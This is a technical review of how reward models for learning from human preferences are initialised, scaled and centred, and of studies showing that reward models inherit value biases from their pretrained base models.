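"Prior" can also mean a constraint that applies throughout training, as it does in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024). The paper's method, Hindsight PRIOR, addresses the problem that a comparison does not show which steps made one clip better.

A transformer network learns to predict the next state from the preceding ones, and its attention weights show which steps it relies on most. The method treats these steps as important. It adds up the reward model's predictions for a labelled segment and divides the total among the steps in proportion to their attention weights α_t:

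$$r_{\text{target},t} = \alpha_t \sum_k \hat r(s_k,a_k)$$

An additional loss moves each predicted reward towards its target. The method does not change the reward model's starting weights, so the model's arbitrary initial predictions still contribute to the first targets.

The level of the initial rewards matters here, although the comparison loss doesn't depend on it, so anyone combining this method with a constant start should choose the constant carefully. Suppose every reward in a 50-step segment is 0.4, so the total is 20. A step with an attention weight of 0.04 gets a target of 0.8, and one with a weight of 0.01 gets 0.2. If every reward is −0.4, the targets are −0.8 and −0.2, so the more important step gets the lower target. If every reward is zero, all the targets are zero and the additional loss has no effect until training on the labels creates some differences.

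Hindsight PRIOR raised the average normalised success rate over six arm tasks from PEBBLE's 0.56 to 0.66, and the normalised return over three walking tasks from 0.48 to 0.59. Dividing the total equally among the steps gave results closer to PEBBLE's, so the attention weights contribute to the improvement. Attention can indicate which steps matter but not whether they are good or bad, and when Verma and Metcalf made the additional loss so large that the labels had little effect, the agent learned nothing.

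An earlier version appears in Verma and Metcalf (2022), *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. On an 8-by-8 grid, it needed 40 comparisons to learn a suitable reward and reach the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96. A suitable reward was negative everywhere and lower further from the goal. PEBBLE's rewards fell with distance but were positive everywhere. When Verma and Metcalf changed the output function to restrict rewards to between −1 and 0, both methods learned the best policy. PEBBLE's slower learning therefore seems to have come largely from the level of its rewards.

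## Starting from a pretrained language model

Developers of chatbots usually start a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text, rather than from random weights. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train it on people's choices between answers. A reward model built this way has detailed knowledge of language before it is trained on any labels. It also inherits preferences that nobody chose, and centring its scores on zero does not remove them.

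### From a language model to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn the text into a vector h of several thousand numbers, and a final matrix turns h into a score for every token that could come next. In the standard design, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes it, a reward model has a single column of weights w in place of that matrix:

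$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h is the vector at the answer's last token. The model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, using one score per answer instead of a sum over steps.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built a reward model on GPT-2. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used GPT-3-style models to learn which summaries of Reddit posts people prefer. The design has changed little since. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds a new output layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

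The main alternative is a generative reward model, which writes a critique of the answer and then gives a score. It needs no randomly initialised output layer, but the choice of starting model matters even more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* found that the same method failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and worked only with a related model trained to reason before answering.

### Training comes before use

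In PEBBLE, the agent starts to follow the reward model after a few labels. Stiennon and colleagues worked in larger batches. They had people compare summaries from existing models and human writers, trained the reward model on all the comparisons, and only then trained the policy on its scores. They released more than 64,000 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting labels while the policy trained, but they still trained the reward model on a first batch of labels before the policy's first update.

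The untrained reward model's scores therefore never direct the policy or determine which answers people compare first. The starting weights matter mainly because they affect what the reward model learns from its labels. Exploration can suffer later if people compare answers from a policy already trained on a biased reward model.

A penalty also keeps the policy π close to the language model it started from, π₀. The policy maximises the average of

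$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

so even a reward model with large errors cannot easily send it towards arbitrary text. An agent in PEBBLE has no such anchor.

### The random output layer

Stiennon and colleagues draw the output weights from N(0, 1/(d+1)), where d is the length of h. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the experiment with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They call this formula a typo and give N(0, 1/√(d+1)) instead. The two formulas agree if the first gives the variance and the second the standard deviation, so there is probably no error.

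In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, d is 4,096 and each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The scores are much larger because each is a sum of 4,096 products. If the entries of h have a variance of 1, as they roughly do after a standard normalisation layer, an answer's initial score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.

But two answers to the same prompt usually have similar vectors. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, their scores would typically differ by √(2 × 0.1), or 0.45, so the untrained model would give one of them a 61% chance of being preferred. For a robot, a difference of 0.1 per step added up to 5 over 50 steps, which gave a 99.3% chance. Random initialisation therefore distorts the first updates much less when the model scores each answer only once.

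The output layer's initial weights still have some effect. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons, because both these weights and the order of the data affected the results, though they do not report by how much. Huang and colleagues used four seeds at each of three model sizes. In this table, ± is the standard deviation between seeds.

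| Parameters | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Level | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.9 |

The seed barely changed the reward model's accuracy but greatly changed the overall level of its scores. At 2.8 billion parameters, this level varied more between seeds than individual scores did within one model. Huang and colleagues presumably recorded these scores before normalising them. The output layer may not be the only cause, because they also used four seeds for the underlying language models. But the pattern is what we would expect from the loss, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to both answers' scores.

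### Setting the level and the scale

In principle, the level doesn't matter to the policy either. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding the same constant to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Stiennon and colleagues use β = 0.05, so raising an answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to any other answer's by e², or about 7. The scale of the scores therefore needs careful control.

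Ziegler and colleagues normalised the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original language model's answers. When they collected labels during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random output layer. Without normalisation, the level and scale of the scores could have jumped at every retraining. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the scores, so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average. Huang and colleagues did the same by adjusting the bias b.

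The level of the scores does matter when the reward also includes a fixed number. Huang and colleagues give a score of −1 to any summary that lacks an end token. If complete summaries averaged 5, this would be a heavy penalty, but if they averaged −5, it would reward the policy for never finishing. Centring the scores at zero makes −1 a penalty on average, though not for every prompt. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model's complete summary scores −3.4 and the human one −1.7, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than either.

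The reward model can also initialise PPO's value network, which predicts the final reward from an incomplete answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is the established standard, although some developers instead add a new output layer to the fine-tuned language model. The copied network's initial predictions are at the right level only for complete answers, because the comparison loss trains the score at the last token. Huang and colleagues found that scores at earlier tokens were almost always negative. In one example, many were around −5, while the final score was 0.65.

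### A penalty that centres the scores

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built centring into training. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the loss leaves a separate constant undetermined for every prompt. Two reward models may settle on different constants, and taking the lower of their scores would then be meaningless. To prevent this, the training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the two scores:

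$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^{+}) + r(x,y^{-})\big)^2$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is small. (The published formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximises, so its sign should be negative.) The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero, so it pulls their average towards zero whether both answers are excellent or terrible. This can make scores harder to compare between prompts.

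Centring remains optional. Hugging Face's widely used training library leaves the penalty off by default, though the *TRL documentation* gives an example coefficient of 0.01. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses a penalty of the same form to train a reward model for mathematical reasoning. In *PerSPL* (2026), centring by itself had little effect on how accurately the model predicted choices, but it made further training on unpaired answers helpful instead of harmful. A likely reason is that an unpaired answer has no second score to cancel the constant.

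Other developers normalise the scores just before the policy uses them. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source implementations of PPO subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023) argues that such steps are unnecessary, because other settings can reproduce their effect.

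Training on ratings instead of comparisons sets the level of the reward directly. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two on the same answers and found that ratings gave much better reward models. But ratings contain more information than comparisons, so the improvement may not come from setting the level.

### Ten public reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied which answers rank highest in ten public reward models. Shifting or rescaling all of a model's scores does not change these rankings. Six of the models started from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing ever, in various phrasings, and half for the worst.

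The words came from a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they do not simply reflect how common the words were in each model's training data.

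The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 on Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, although by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most to a policy trained to maximise reward. The top ten tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. Both families therefore favoured communion words, and Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based ones.

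A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score those words higher or lower.

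Family and size are partly confounded in the ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models themselves and found that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both before and after instruction training.

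They also treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that had trained on some reward. As in direct preference optimisation, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities reveals that reward. They weighted the ratio by the average probability, to ignore tokens that neither model would produce:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. For "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

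### Different base models, identical training data

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. The Gemma model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher, while the Llama model came to rank communion words such as "families" higher.

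The "start" in these results is the first checkpoint, taken after 1,000 steps of 16 comparisons each, rather than the untrained reward model. Before training, the output layer is random, so the scores it gives the words are arbitrary. The measured gap appeared after the models had learned different rankings from the same 16,000 labels.

They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data helped, and removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Runs with less data also had fewer training steps, but the gap on the first dataset stopped narrowing long before training ended, which suggests that new comparisons matter more than more passes through old ones.

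The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, preferred communion words even more strongly than Gemma's did. On the first dataset, the gap did not narrow, and a gap between Qwen and Llama remained with 106,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between public Llama- and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

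Christian and colleagues acknowledge that single-word answers cover only a narrow range of questions and that comparing words between models with different vocabularies takes care. They also note that they trained only small models, from three families, and followed only two kinds of value through training. They expect that removing biases in many values at once could take more data.

They mention fixed seeds but do not report repeated runs, so all the Llama runs may have started from the same random output layer, which could explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the language models' own probabilities show a matching pattern. They also did not train a policy on these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is an inference from the highest-scoring words.

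### Why centring leaves the bias in place

As with robots, a reward model with a zero output layer learns from its first label to give higher rewards to whatever resembles the preferred option more than the rejected one. Here the resemblance depends on the vectors h, which come from the language model, so the same label can have different effects with different base models. Suppose people prefer a warm answer to a curt one. With one base model, this label might raise the reward for "love" by 0.3 and for "freedom" by 0.1, because the vector for "love" is closer to the warm answer's. With another, it might raise "love" by 0.1 and "freedom" by 0.3. Subtracting the average of 0.2 leaves "love" at 0.1 and "freedom" at −0.1 with the first base model, and the reverse with the second, so the two reward models still rank the words differently.

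Neither starting from a constant reward nor normalisation changes which answers the language model represents as similar. Further training can change this because it also adjusts the layers that produce h, but only as far as needed to fit the comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues provide independent evidence that these inner layers matter more than the random choices made during reward training. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data similar to their training data. When picking the best of 16 new answers, two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time, while those from the same pretraining seed agreed more often. The members of an ensemble built on a single language model can therefore agree on a wrong answer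 because they inherit the same errors.

### Related findings and possible remedies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that the base model's influence also persists in chatbots themselves. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be either. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, using both PPO and direct preference optimisation. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the base model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the algorithm.

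This is not a replication of Christian and colleagues' result, because all the PPO runs used the same reward model. The lasting differences between Qwen and Llama must therefore have come from the policies' own starting weights. There was an exception under PPO, where all four combinations of model and dataset ended up with a similar balance between appearing informative and appearing kind.

The reward model built from Qwen also had the strongest preference for communion words in one study, while in the other, Qwen as a chatbot gave more weight to information and slightly less to kindness than Llama did. These results do not contradict each other, because the models differed in size and the tests measured different things. But they suggest that a reward model's bias in scoring single words may not predict how a chatbot treats people.

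No one appears to have repeated the controlled training with several seeds or larger models. Christian and colleagues suggest filtering, reweighting or adding data as possible remedies. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) develops one form of reweighting. It estimates how each training pair affects the reward model's errors on a benchmark, gives each pair a new weight and retrains the model. It targets surface cues that predict people's choices in the training data, so it does not test whether reweighting can remove a bias inherited from pretraining.

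Far fewer than 100,000 comparisons might be enough if they addressed the bias directly. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, reward models trained on 1,000 pairs came to prefer harmful answers much more often than language models trained on the same pairs. People labelling general preference data rarely have to choose between agency and communion. An experimenter could add a few thousand comparisons that require this choice, then check whether reward models from different base models agree on new prompts.
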